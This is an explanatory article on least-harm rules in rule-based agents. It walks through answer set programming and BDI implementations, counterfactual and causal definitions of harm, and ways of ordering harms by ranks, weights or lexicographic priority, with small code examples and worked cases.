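# Ranking harms and choosing the least harmful action in rule-based agents

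## What a least-harm rule is and what kinds of program carry it out

A rule-based agent is a program that chooses its actions by applying explicitly written rules to its information about a situation. A least-harm rule is any rule that makes such an agent prefer actions with less harmful outcomes. Work on these rules belongs to machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and moral philosophy to try to build programs and robots that behave acceptably towards people. Most of the systems are research prototypes from 2007 to 2024, and their builders usually tested them on a few invented cases.

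*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case. A fire has started on the top floor of a building full of employees, and only one robot is available. It can put out the fire, lead the employees outside, or raise the alarm and call the fire department, and it can do several of these in sequence. Employees who do not get out immediately are injured, and the fire damages more of the building the longer it burns.

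To apply a least-harm rule here, the robot's program needs five things:

1. A list of options: the three actions and the sequences that the robot can make of them.
2. A prediction for each option, for instance that employees will suffer injuries if the robot goes to the fire first.
3. A description of harms, which picks out the features of a predicted outcome that count against it. An injured employee surely does; a burnt office may.
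4. An order over those harms, so that the program can compare an outcome with injuries to an outcome with a gutted top floor.
5. A rule that selects: given the predictions and the order, it returns the option or options that the robot may carry out.

Limarga and colleagues express most of this in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. The options are a set of plans, and axioms about each action supply the predictions. A predicate marks certain statements as harmful, and a selection function picks out the permitted plans. Statements are either harmful or not, and the paper leaves degrees of harm for future work.

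The omission affects which plans are allowed, even when the robot, the fire and the predictions stay the same. The harm-avoidance rule rejects any plan that ends in a harm which another available plan would have avoided. If injury is the only harm, five plans pass, and all begin with evacuation. If fire damage is the only harm, five plans pass, and all begin by dealing with the fire. If both count equally, no plan passes, because each harm is avoidable but no plan avoids both. A separate scoring rule looks at safety first and considers the fire only among the plans that keep everyone safe. It leaves two plans: evacuate and extinguish, with or without a call to the fire department afterwards.

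### Consequentialism and forbidden acts

Least-harm rules are consequentialist, which means they judge whether an act is right only by its consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, directs an agent to produce the greatest total well-being, so benefits to some people can outweigh injuries to others. A least-harm rule counts only the harms. Limarga and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because programmers often find it easier to say which outcomes are harmful than to assign a single value to every state of the world.

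Deontological theories, by contrast, judge an act by whether it fits certain rules or duties. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a woman on the subway who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man. A consequentialist approves because the pain she spares him outweighs the teenagers' amusement, while a deontologist approves because she fulfilled a duty to help people in distress.

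The two agree about the woman on the subway, but they can disagree about plans that lead to identical end states. Limarga and colleagues define a property called consequential equivalence, which requires a consequentialist principle to permit both such plans or neither. Suppose the robot can empty the building by truthfully announcing a fire or by falsely announcing a free lunch on the lawn, with the same end state either way. A consequentialist rule must treat the two plans alike, but a rule that forbids lying rejects the lunch announcement whatever its results.

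An agent built out of rules need not be deontological. A programmer can write "take the least harmful option" as if-then rules as easily as "never lie". *Rule utilitarianism*, a consequentialist theory, recommends following the rules that maximise well-being in the long run. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), a critique of a moral-reasoning test for language models, points out that deontology and rule utilitarianism both have rules, but differ in structure and in how they select those rules.

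Both kinds of theory are hard to program. Tolmeijer and colleagues list several problems with consequentialism: some effects are hard to foresee or would have happened anyway, different measures of utility give different answers, and it is hard to compute everything in time. Rules that forbid actions grow longer as exceptions accumulate, and they can conflict. Somebody then has to rank the rules by importance, which is much the same job as ranking harms.

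### Answer set programming

Many of the prototypes use answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming. The programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and a general-purpose program, the solver, computes the sets of conclusions that they support. These sets are the answer sets, or stable models. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, a textbook draft, dates the method to 1999 and teaches it with clingo, a solver from the University of Potsdam. In clingo's notation ":-" reads "if", a comma reads "and", and a capital letter stands for a variable. A much reduced version of the fire robot takes five lines:

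```
option(evacuate).
option(extinguish).
delays_rescue(extinguish).
injures(A) :- delays_rescue(A), staff_inside, not refuge.
permitted(A) :- option(A), not injures(A).
```

The first three lines are facts, which state that the robot has two options and that fighting the fire delays the rescue. The fourth line is a rule that an action injures people if it delays the rescue, staff are inside, and they have no fireproof refuge. The last line permits any option for which the program cannot derive an injury. The word "not" is default negation, which holds when the program cannot derive a statement, even without proof that the statement is false.

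Given these lines, the solver replaces the variable A with the constants in the program and returns one answer set, which contains the three facts together with `permitted(evacuate)` and `permitted(extinguish)`. The program does not state that any staff are in the building, so the solver cannot derive an injury, and both actions are permitted.

If we add the fact `staff_inside.` and run the solver again, it now derives `injures(extinguish)`, and `permitted(extinguish)` drops out of the answer set. If we also add `refuge.`, the permission returns. In classical logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when premises are added. Logicians call ASP's kind of reasoning *nonmonotonic* because a new fact can withdraw an old conclusion. The review article *Answer Set Programming at a Glance* gives an example with the same pattern, in which lightning breaks a lamp unless the owner has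 installed a lightning rod.

ASP is usually chosen for ethics because it can handle rules with exceptions. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, report a common understanding that ethical rules are default rules, which allow exceptions. For example, "Do not break down doors" has an exception when someone is trapped behind one. They also value the readability of logic rules, since a person can inspect them and ask why the program permitted an action. Readability is a merit, but it doesn't ensure that the rules are good.

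The programmer has to supply the exceptions. The refuge fact changes the result only because line four already contains "not refuge". A programmer who expects more exceptions can write "not exception(A)" once and add a rule for `exception` whenever a new exception turns up.

Default negation creates its own risk here. A robot with a broken camera never adds `staff_inside`, so its program still permits it to fight the fire first. ASP's second operator, strong negation, can prevent this. Clingo writes it as a minus sign, and it holds only if the program can derive that a statement is false. If line four contains `not -staff_inside` instead of `staff_inside`, the program treats people as in danger until it has positive evidence that the building is empty, so a robot that lacks this information may no longer fight the fire first.

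A program may also have several answer sets, or none. *Answer Set Programming at a Glance* gives the two rules "open if not closed" and "closed if not open". Ordinary step-by-step derivation cannot reach either conclusion, so answer sets are defined by guess and check. We guess a set of conclusions, say `open` alone, and delete every rule that has "not" before a member of the guess, which removes the rule for `closed`. We then delete the remaining "not" conditions and derive what follows. The result is `open`, which matches the guess, so `open` alone is an answer set. By the same test, `closed` alone is another.

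Answer set programming (ASP) is useful for a least-harm rule because the programmer can let the solver choose freely among the actions and obtain one answer set per action, each containing that action's predicted consequences. Ganascia's programs on lying use ASP, as do later programs by Berreby and colleagues that compare several ethical principles.

### Belief-desire-intention agents

ASP is a way of drawing conclusions, but a robot also needs a program that runs continuously, notices changes and keeps track of what the robot was doing. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming provides this. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan describe the BDI model as the basis of much research on symbolic agents. The programmer gives the agent goals, a library of plans, and beliefs, which are statements stored as true. An intention is a plan the agent has adopted but not yet finished.

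Each plan in the library has the form "trigger : guard, then body". The trigger is an event, the guard is a condition on the agent's present beliefs, and the body is a list of steps. In the notation of AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language, the fire robot might have three plans:

```
+fire : staff_inside     <- evacuate; extinguish.
+fire : not staff_inside <- extinguish.
+fire : true             <- call_fire_department.
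```

In one turn of the agent's reasoning cycle, a smoke detector goes off and the agent adds the belief `fire`, which counts as an event. The agent collects the plans whose trigger matches that event, in this case all three, and tests their guards. If `staff_inside` is among its beliefs, it rules out the second plan. It then adopts one of the remaining two as an intention, carries out one step of it, and checks its sensors again. On the next turn it may continue with the same intention or respond to something new.

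The agent does not predict the results of its plans during that cycle. The guards concern only the present, and the notation has no way to represent a plan's results, so any foresight comes from the programmer who wrote the plan library. Working without prediction makes the agent faster. Xu (2020), in *Extending BDI Agents with Robust Program Execution, Adaptive Plan Library*, attributes the fast reasoning cycle of BDI agents to the way they expand plans according to context.

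A BDI agent therefore already has one of the five parts, the list of options. It also has a place for the selection rule, which applies when more than one plan has passed its guard. By default, Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak, takes whichever of these plans comes first in the file. A least-harm rule would replace that default, but it needs information about harm that ordinary plans lack. The Ethan language supplies this information by recording which ethical concerns a plan may violate. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes another approach, the consequence engine, a separate component that evaluates the outcomes of actions by simulation and selects the most ethical option.

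Both families of language are still in use. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) reviews attempts to add learning to BDI agents, and *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) covers writing plans. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) is closer to ranking harms, as it presents a framework for reasoning about the penalties for breaking a policy.

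### From Asimov's First Law to working prototypes

Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 short story, before any program could follow a rule against harm. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act. Limarga and colleagues match these two halves to two of their own principles, one against causing new harm and one in favour of removing existing harm. Their harm-avoidance rule combines the two principles, and it left the robot in the burning building with no permitted plan. The First Law can also leave a robot with no permitted action, because it does not rank harms. For example, a robot that can reach only one of two drowning swimmers breaks the law whatever it does.

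Programs followed some sixty years later. Jeremy, a 2004 system by Anderson and colleagues, calculated the net pleasure that each action would bring to everyone affected and recommended the action with the most. Ganascia (2006) applied answer set programming to the subject in *Modeling Ethical Rules with ASP* and developed the approach in papers published in 2007. Also in 2007, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an *ethical governor* for armed military robots, a component that checks each proposed use of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that violates them. That governor starts from prohibitions, whereas a robot built by Winfield and colleagues in 2014 simulated what would happen if it acted.

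The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues covers 49 papers and lists more deontological systems (fifteen) than consequentialist ones (nine). When hybrids that contain an element of either theory are included, 24 systems have a deontological part and 20 have a consequentialist part. Limarga and colleagues cite this survey to support their claim that consequentialism has been the dominant approach so far, but its counts contradict that claim. The systems were also immature. Over half of the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, and few authors published their code.

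A newer review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), also found no consequentialist lead. It covers only papers published before January 2024 on agents that learn from rewards and penalties. It lists twelve deontological works, eleven distinct consequentialist ones and thirteen more that rely on the values of human experts. Its method even favoured consequentialism by applying that label to papers that did not explicitly encode rules or norms. Consequentialism may seem dominant partly because of the wider machine learning literature, where, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), it has thrived while most deontological papers remain theoretical.

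Papers differ in how they label these programs. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the 2016 system of Dennis and colleagues, which ranks the ethical breaches its plans may involve, as deontological. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) lists the same work under "Do No Harm", a heading with far fewer entries in that review than utilitarianism. An agent that ranks possible breaches and chooses the plan with the least serious one follows a least-harm rule under either label.

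## Stating what counts as a harm and which harms an action causes

Before a program can compare harms, its programmer has to state what a harm is. The shortest way is a list. Limarga and colleagues marked certain statements about the burning building as harmful and left it at that. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, list rights instead, and treat an event as undesirable if one of its effects is to violate a right. In clingo's notation this takes one rule:

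```
undesirable(E) :- effect(E, neg(R)), right(R).
```

Such a list is easy to write and inspect, but it does not record severity, so a sprained ankle counts the same as a broken spine if both fall under "injured". It may also leave out who is harmed, in which case one injured employee counts the same as twenty. A programmer can fix both problems by adding detail, for example by writing `injured(Person, Severity)`. Recording whether the agent caused the harm is harder, because a list describes states of the world and the same state can come about in many ways.

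*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes two shortcuts that programmers take when specifying which harms an action causes. Both appear in programs for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. Some programmers write the death into the action, so that "pull the lever" has the direct effect "one person dies". The program then represents pulling the lever in the same way as shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the action and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley is diverted, the program attributes that death to the agent at the lever.

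### Worse off than otherwise

According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. The baseline is the state of affairs with which we compare the outcome. The comparison identifies who is harmed and how much. It also implies that the agent at the lever does not harm the hitman's victim, because the victim would have died whatever happened to the trolley.

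Philosophers have found cases where the counterfactual account gives the wrong answer. Suppose Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off and, on this account, did not harm him. This is *pre-emption*, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses the Batman case and adds one in which a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, whom a rebel group was about to massacre. The refugees would have died either way, yet most people would say that the drone harmed them.

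The account also implies harm in cases where there seems to be none. For example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him, although it seems more natural to say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Omissions in general raise the same difficulty. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who fails to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require, and a bystander with no duty of care who also does not treat the patient. If the patient dies and treatment would have saved him, both omissions left him worse off. We would usually say that only the doctor harmed him.

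The omission cases require a better choice of baseline. A doctor who owes the patient treatment should be compared with a doctor who gives it, and a bystander with one who walks past. Batman's heart attack requires a better account of causation instead, because the right baseline is clearly "no heart attack" and he would still die without it.

### Rival accounts, and the proposal to drop the concept

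Causal accounts of harm do not compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened. In Elizabeth Harman's version, you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This is close to the programmer's list, with the word "cause" added. Richens and colleagues object that the account does not explain how to establish causation, and that some harms leave the victim in a good state, as when someone steals half of your lottery winnings.

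Matthew Hanser's event-based account equates harm with losing a basic good or being kept from gaining one. We can use it to establish that a patient suffered a harm, but not to distinguish a death that the doctor caused from one that the disease caused. On Thomas Bontly's contrastive account, an event harms you if that event, rather than some alternative, caused your present state rather than a better one.

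Ben Bradley drew a more drastic conclusion in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012). In the passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he argues that the counterexamples to the comparative account look fatal, that no rival account has become widely accepted, and that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble". He would replace it with better-behaved concepts. A programmer could follow this advice by deleting the predicate `harm` and writing separate predicates for "dies", "is worse off than if the robot had done nothing" and "lost something through the robot's action".

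Beckers and colleagues think the word "harm" is too important to give up. The proposal for the EU's AI Act contained over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", and autonomous systems have no informal understanding of harm to rely on. Both Beckers and colleagues and Richens and colleagues noticed that many of Bradley's puzzles were old puzzles about causation, for which computer scientists already had formal tools. In 2022 each group published a definition of harm built on those tools, but the definitions conflict.

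### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual account and make the baseline explicit. Whoever asks about harm must name a default action, and the harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under that default:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action)

Utility here is a number for how good the outcome is for the person concerned. The "max" means that only losses count, so a gain to one patient cannot cancel a loss to another. Gains go into a separate sum, the expected benefit.

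Richens and colleagues' main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments leave 80% alive, but they say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

To calculate the harm we need to know how the same patient would fare under each option. Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits: 50% of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% resist treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Among 1,000 patients this gives six groups:

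| Patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | live | live | live |
| 100 | live | live | die |
| 240 | die | live | live |
| 60 | die | live | die |
| 160 | die | die | live |
| 40 | die | die | die |

With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies under it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the 100 patients in the second row, so its expected harm is 0.1. It also has the larger benefit, saving 400 patients who would otherwise have died, compared with 300 for treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 300 patients for both treatments. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so an agent that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish the treatments.

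A least-harm rule can distinguish the two treatments, but with this baseline, leaving all 1,000 patients untreated also scores zero for harm, because an action cannot be worse than itself. A rule that only minimised harm would therefore rank treatment 1 and no treatment equally, even though 300 more people would die without treatment. Richens and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility. With a multiple of one, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and no treatment scores 0.5.

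The default matters just as much when we compare the treatments. If we use each treatment as the default for the other, treatment 1 harms the 160 patients whom only treatment 2 would have saved, and treatment 2 harms the 100 and the 60 whom treatment 1 would have saved. The scores are then equal, so treatment 1 is no longer preferred.

To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues measure harm along chosen causal paths. For example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. To find the harm Alice does directly, we imagine that she does not rob him but keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so Eve does not rob him either. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice has harmed him.

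The causal model does not determine whether to use the direct harm or the total harm, so the user of the definition must decide. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the theft. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting.

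### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility rather than a default action. The default utility is a level of well-being below which harm becomes possible, and they combine it with a stricter analysis of causation.

Under the *but-for test*, the ordinary legal test of causation, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Beckers and colleagues use a definition from Halpern's earlier work that relaxes this test by letting us hold some facts fixed at their actual values while we imagine the act away. In the Batman case, the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and imagine away the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

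An action then harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's actual utility is below the default.
2. There is an alternative action such that the actual one, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so his default is "no clubs", the first condition fails, and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be "clubs" and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no method for choosing the default. They consider disagreement about it useful because it shows what two people who dispute a harm actually disagree about.

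They add a third condition for *strict harm*: the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have left the person even worse off. In their example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its lane. The driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, but the cars will collide in eight. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. Being unhurt has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0, and the default utility is 1. Because Bob did not hit the other car, we may hold that fact fixed when we consider what would have happened if the car had not steered. Bob would then be unhurt, so the car has harmed him. It has not strictly harmed him, because with nothing held fixed, not steering would have led to the collision.

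Bob disagrees, saying he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as an option, and if Bob is right about his driving, then steering into the fence strictly harmed him. The verdict depends on which options the modeller lists, even when everyone agrees about what happened.

To apply a least-harm rule, an agent must determine how much harm each action causes as well as whether it causes any. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes the default utility or the utility of the better outcome in condition 2, whichever is lower, and subtracts the utility of the actual outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest of these differences. In the fence example, the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

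### Where the two definitions disagree

*Quantifying Harm* counts treatment 1 as harming 16% of patients and treatment 2 as harming 20%, while Richens and colleagues count zero and 10% (see the table above). Treatment 1 harms the 160 patients whom treatment 2 would have saved, because *Quantifying Harm* compares all the options at once instead of measuring each against no treatment. Treatment 2 harms all 200 of the patients it kills. These include the 40 in the last row, who would have died whatever the doctor did. They presumably count as harmed because the allergic reaction killed them before the disease could. Batman's heart attack is the same kind of case. Both counts rank treatment 1 as less harmful than treatment 2, but under the count in *Quantifying Harm*, leaving everyone untreated harms at least 460 patients, so a least-harm rule would no longer rank it equal to treatment 1.

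Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can hide harm. For example, a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If prescribing the standard drug is the default, the doctor's action counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to have done. To learn whether the drug itself is harmful, we should compare it with no drug. This answers the objection only if whoever asks the question knows which comparison is relevant, and a robot will have to get that from its programmer.

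Their own counterexamples target the freedom to hold facts fixed. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer does not swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue, and another shoots him because the officer does not. Since the first sharpshooter did not fire, we may hold that fact fixed, imagine a rescue, and conclude that the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank. That seems wrong, because no rescue could have succeeded.

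Another case challenges the default utility. Bob has one dollar, Alice steals some money from him, and Eve takes pity and gives him the same amount. Bob ends with the dollar he started with. If that is his default, the first condition fails and the theft does not count as a harm. To make it count, we would have to set Bob's default above anything he ever had.

Richens and colleagues also point out that the search through alternatives and fixed facts is intractable for large models. Beckers and colleagues accept this, but expect models of harm to have few variables.

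Neither group designed its definition mainly for an agent that minimises harm and does nothing else, and Bob's car shows how badly that can go. The table applies each definition to the two options in the original model:

| Measure of harm | Steer into fence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beckers and colleagues, strict harm | 0 | 0.5 |
| Richens and colleagues, default "do nothing" | 0 | 0 |
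| Richens and colleagues, default "steer into fence" | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row is a tie because steering into the fence leaves Bob 0.5 worse off than being unhurt, and doing nothing leaves him 0.5 worse off than steering into the fence. In two of the four rows, a least-harm rule gives no reason to prefer a lesser injury to a severe one. A program that compared only the predicted outcomes, ignoring causation, would steer into the fence. Adding "alert Bob" to the model also breaks the first tie, because doing nothing then scores 1, the fence 0.5 and the alert 0.

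The dispute was still open in 2026. An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* from that year, then under review, repeats the objections to but-for causation, comparing each treatment separately with no treatment, and using the untreated outcome as the default. It also connects these objections to a newer debate about harm in precision medicine.

### Deriving causes in a logic program

Both definitions start from equations that someone has written for the specific case. An agent that plans its own actions instead has a description of what each action does, and it needs to derive the causal links from that description. Berreby and colleagues derived them in ASP using the event calculus, a set of logical rules for working out what is true at each time from the events that occur. Facts that can change over time, such as "the train is on the side track", are called *fluents*. Each event has fluents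 as preconditions and changes others. Some events are the agent's actions, and the rest happen automatically once their preconditions hold.

Three rules do most of the work. Here they are in clingo's notation, with `leads_to` as the name of the causal link:

```
leads_to(E,F) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), holds(F,T+1).
leads_to(F,E) :- holds(F,T), occurs(E,T), precondition(F,E).
leads_to(X,Z) :- leads_to(X,Y), leads_to(Y,Z).
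```

The first rule links an event to a fluent that it makes true, the second links a fluent to an event that it enables, and the third joins these links into chains. In the trolley program, pulling the switch only moves the train from one track to the other. Being on the side track enables the train to run along it, running brings it to the section where a person stands, and being there enables a crash that kills the person. The solver derives from this chain that pulling the switch causes the death, so no one has to write that into the program.

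The rules handle pre-emption without counterfactuals. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his if she had not. Only Suzy's throw occurs, so only her throw has the broken bottle as a consequence. But if Billy also throws and his rock arrives a moment later, the first rule wrongly counts him as a cause too, because his throw occurs, it has "broken" among its effects, and the bottle is broken afterwards. The programmer can prevent this by making an intact bottle a precondition of the event, but has to think of it in advance.

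Prevention needs separate rules because a prevented event never happens. For Berreby and colleagues, one event prevents another if it removes a fluent on which the other depends, directly or further back along the chain, if all the other preconditions hold, and if the other event does not happen by some other route. Pulling the switch therefore prevents the crash with the five workmen, but it would not have done so if they had already left the track. To find the dependencies, the program keeps a second set of links that records what could lead to what, whether or not it happened. The program therefore does not need to simulate the world twice and compare the results.

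Berreby and colleagues use both relations to program the *doctrine of double effect*, which allows some actions with a bad side effect but forbids using the bad effect as a means to the good one. Their agent can stop the train from hitting five workmen by pulling a switch or by pushing an onlooker off a bridge. Either way one person dies and five live, so comparing end states cannot distinguish the two actions. If the agent pushes the onlooker, the crash that kills the onlooker prevents the crash with the workmen. The program forbids the push because one undesirable event is the means of preventing another. If the agent pulls the switch, the workmen are safe as soon as the train leaves the main track, and the death on the side track prevents nothing.

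The 2015 program does not cover omissions, although the paper mentions someone who fails to rescue a drowning child. The rule for prevention applies only to events that occur, and no rule covers a harm that the agent could have prevented but did not. In the test program, the agent must choose either the switch or the push, so it cannot stand by.

### Two factories and one polluted lake

Sarmiento and colleagues continue this line of work, concentrating on harms with more than one sufficient cause. In their example, a village takes its water from a river that flows out of a lake, and its water plant stops working once pollution in the lake reaches a threshold. Two factories, each run by an automated agent, discharge waste into the lake. One makes internet-connected speakers and the other makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally cleans its waste first, but its treatment plant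 is out of order. Either factory's waste alone is enough to reach the threshold. Both agents start production at the same time, and the villagers lose their water.

Under the but-for test, the speaker factory is not a cause of the village losing its water, because the medicine factory would still have polluted the lake if the speaker factory had not started production. The same reasoning applies to the medicine factory, so neither factory counts as a cause. Two least-harm agents that each consider only the difference their own factory makes will therefore both conclude that production is harmless.

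Sarmiento and colleagues replace the but-for test with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. One sufficient set here contains the speaker factory's production, and the other contains the medicine factory's production and the broken treatment plant. Every condition in both sets was present, and neither set is sufficient without its factory's production, so both factories are causes.

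Their ASP program reaches this result by working backwards from the harm:

1. The villagers have no water at time 3 because the water plant failed at time 2.
2. The plant failed because pollution was over the limit, which a discharge at time 1 had brought about.
3. The discharge happened because there was waste from the speaker factory, or waste from the medicine factory together with a broken treatment plant. Both parts of this "or" were true.
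4. The waste came from the two decisions to start production at time 0.

The search stops at an agent's decision or at a condition that was there at the start, like the broken treatment plant.

If the medicine factory starts a few hours after the speaker factory, pollution is already over the limit by the time of its discharge. The program counts a fluent as an effect of an event only if the fluent was not true beforehand, a check that the 2015 rules lack. The later discharge therefore has no effect in the program, which breaks the causal chain and leaves the speaker factory as the only cause. This result depends on how the programmer has described pollution. In the story the second discharge doubles the pollution, but the program has a single fluent for "over the limit", which is either true or false. If twice the pollution takes twice as long to clear, the medicine factory has done harm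 that this program cannot represent.

In the simultaneous case, the definition that Beckers and colleagues use would instead count the two factories' production together as a cause. Each factory's production would be part of that cause but not a cause by itself. Sarmiento and colleagues reject such definitions because they involve imagining combinations of facts that could not occur together, as in the case of the drowning soldier. They quote Halpern's admission that in such cases he is "sort of violating the way the world works".

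Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program derives exactly the causes that meet their definition, for conditions written in a standard logical form. The proof assumes that the outcomes of events are certain and that time moves in steps. They also follow Wright in separating causation from responsibility. Their test gives the same result for both factories, although one makes speakers and the other keeps patients alive, so any difference between them must come from a later judgement of how much each consequence matters. Like the 2015 program, theirs has no rule for harm that an agent fails to prevent. It does not count an agent as a cause if the agent could have repaired the treatment plant but left it broken. They leave prevention to future work.

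## Putting harms in order with ranks, weights or priorities

A program that can identify both factories as causes of the villagers' loss of water still needs an ordering of harms to compare that loss with a shortage of medicine. A programmer can express this ordering with ranks, weights or priorities, each of which relies on different assumptions about the harms.

### Why ranks do not add up

A rank gives only the place of a harm in an order. Suppose the programmer of a hospital delivery robot ranks annoying someone as 1, bruising someone as 2 and breaking someone's bone as 3. The robot has two plans. Plan A breaks one person's bone, and plan B bruises two people. It is tempting to add up the ranks and take the smaller total:

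| Numbers for annoyance, bruise, fracture | Plan A: one fracture | Plan B: two bruises | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 1, 2, 10 | 10 | 4 | B |

Both rows put the three harms in the same order, so they are equally correct as ranks. But the robot breaks a bone under the first numbering and bruises two people under the second, because the sum depends on the gaps between the numbers. The programmer never intended those gaps to mean anything.

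Some comparisons do come out the same under every numbering. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the number of harms in a plan at rank 1 or above, rank 2 or above, and rank 3. If the ranks carry the numbers w₁, w₂ and w₃, the plan's total is

w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃

As long as the numbers are positive and increasing, all three multipliers are positive, so a plan never has a larger total than another if each of its counts is equal or lower. For example, two bruises are better than a fracture and a bruise under any such numbering. This rule doesn't decide between plans A and B, because A has more harms at rank 3 and B has more at rank 2 or above. To choose between them, the programmer has to specify something about the harms beyond their ranks.

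### Weights and lexicographic order

One way to order harms is to give them weights. If an annoyance has a weight of 1, a bruise 2 and a fracture 10, a fracture counts as much as five bruises or ten annoyances, and adding the weights makes sense. This assumes that all the harms fit on one scale, and that the tenth bruise adds as much as the first. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the choice, but adding the same amount to each can. With weights of 11, 12 and 20, plan A's one fracture scores 20 and plan B's two bruises score 24, so the robot again chooses plan A.

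The other way is lexicographic order, which compares plans by the gravest class of harm first and uses lesser classes only to break ties. The robot counts fractures and considers bruises only if both plans cause the same number of fractures. It therefore chooses plan B, and would do so even if plan B bruised two hundred people. The programmer needs no weights, but must accept that no number of lesser harms can outweigh one graver harm. Some pairs of harms may not fit either approach because neither harm is worse than the other (see the next section).

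Weights can imitate a lexicographic order if the number of harms has a limit. Take four classes, with class 1 the least serious, at most ten harms in each class, and weights of 1, 11, 121 and 1,331:

| Largest total without a harm in the higher class | One harm in the higher class |
|---|---|
| Ten in class 1: 10 | One in class 2: 11 |
| Ten in each of classes 1 and 2: 120 | One in class 3: 121 |
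| Ten in each of classes 1 to 3: 1,330 | One in class 4: 1,331 |

If each harm in class 1 has weight 1 and each harm in class 2 has weight 11, ten harms in class 1 total 10, one less than a single harm in class 2. Eleven harms in class 1 tie with it, and twelve outweigh it, which violates the intended ranking. Suppose class 1 is annoyance, class 2 is bruising, and the programmer chose these weights for a ward with ten beds. In a lobby with twelve visitors, the robot will bruise one person to avoid annoying all twelve.

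In general, if no class can contain more than n harms, class k needs a weight of (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹. The worst that all the lower classes can add up to is then

n × [1 + (n + 1) + … + (n + 1)ᵏ⁻²] = (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ − 1

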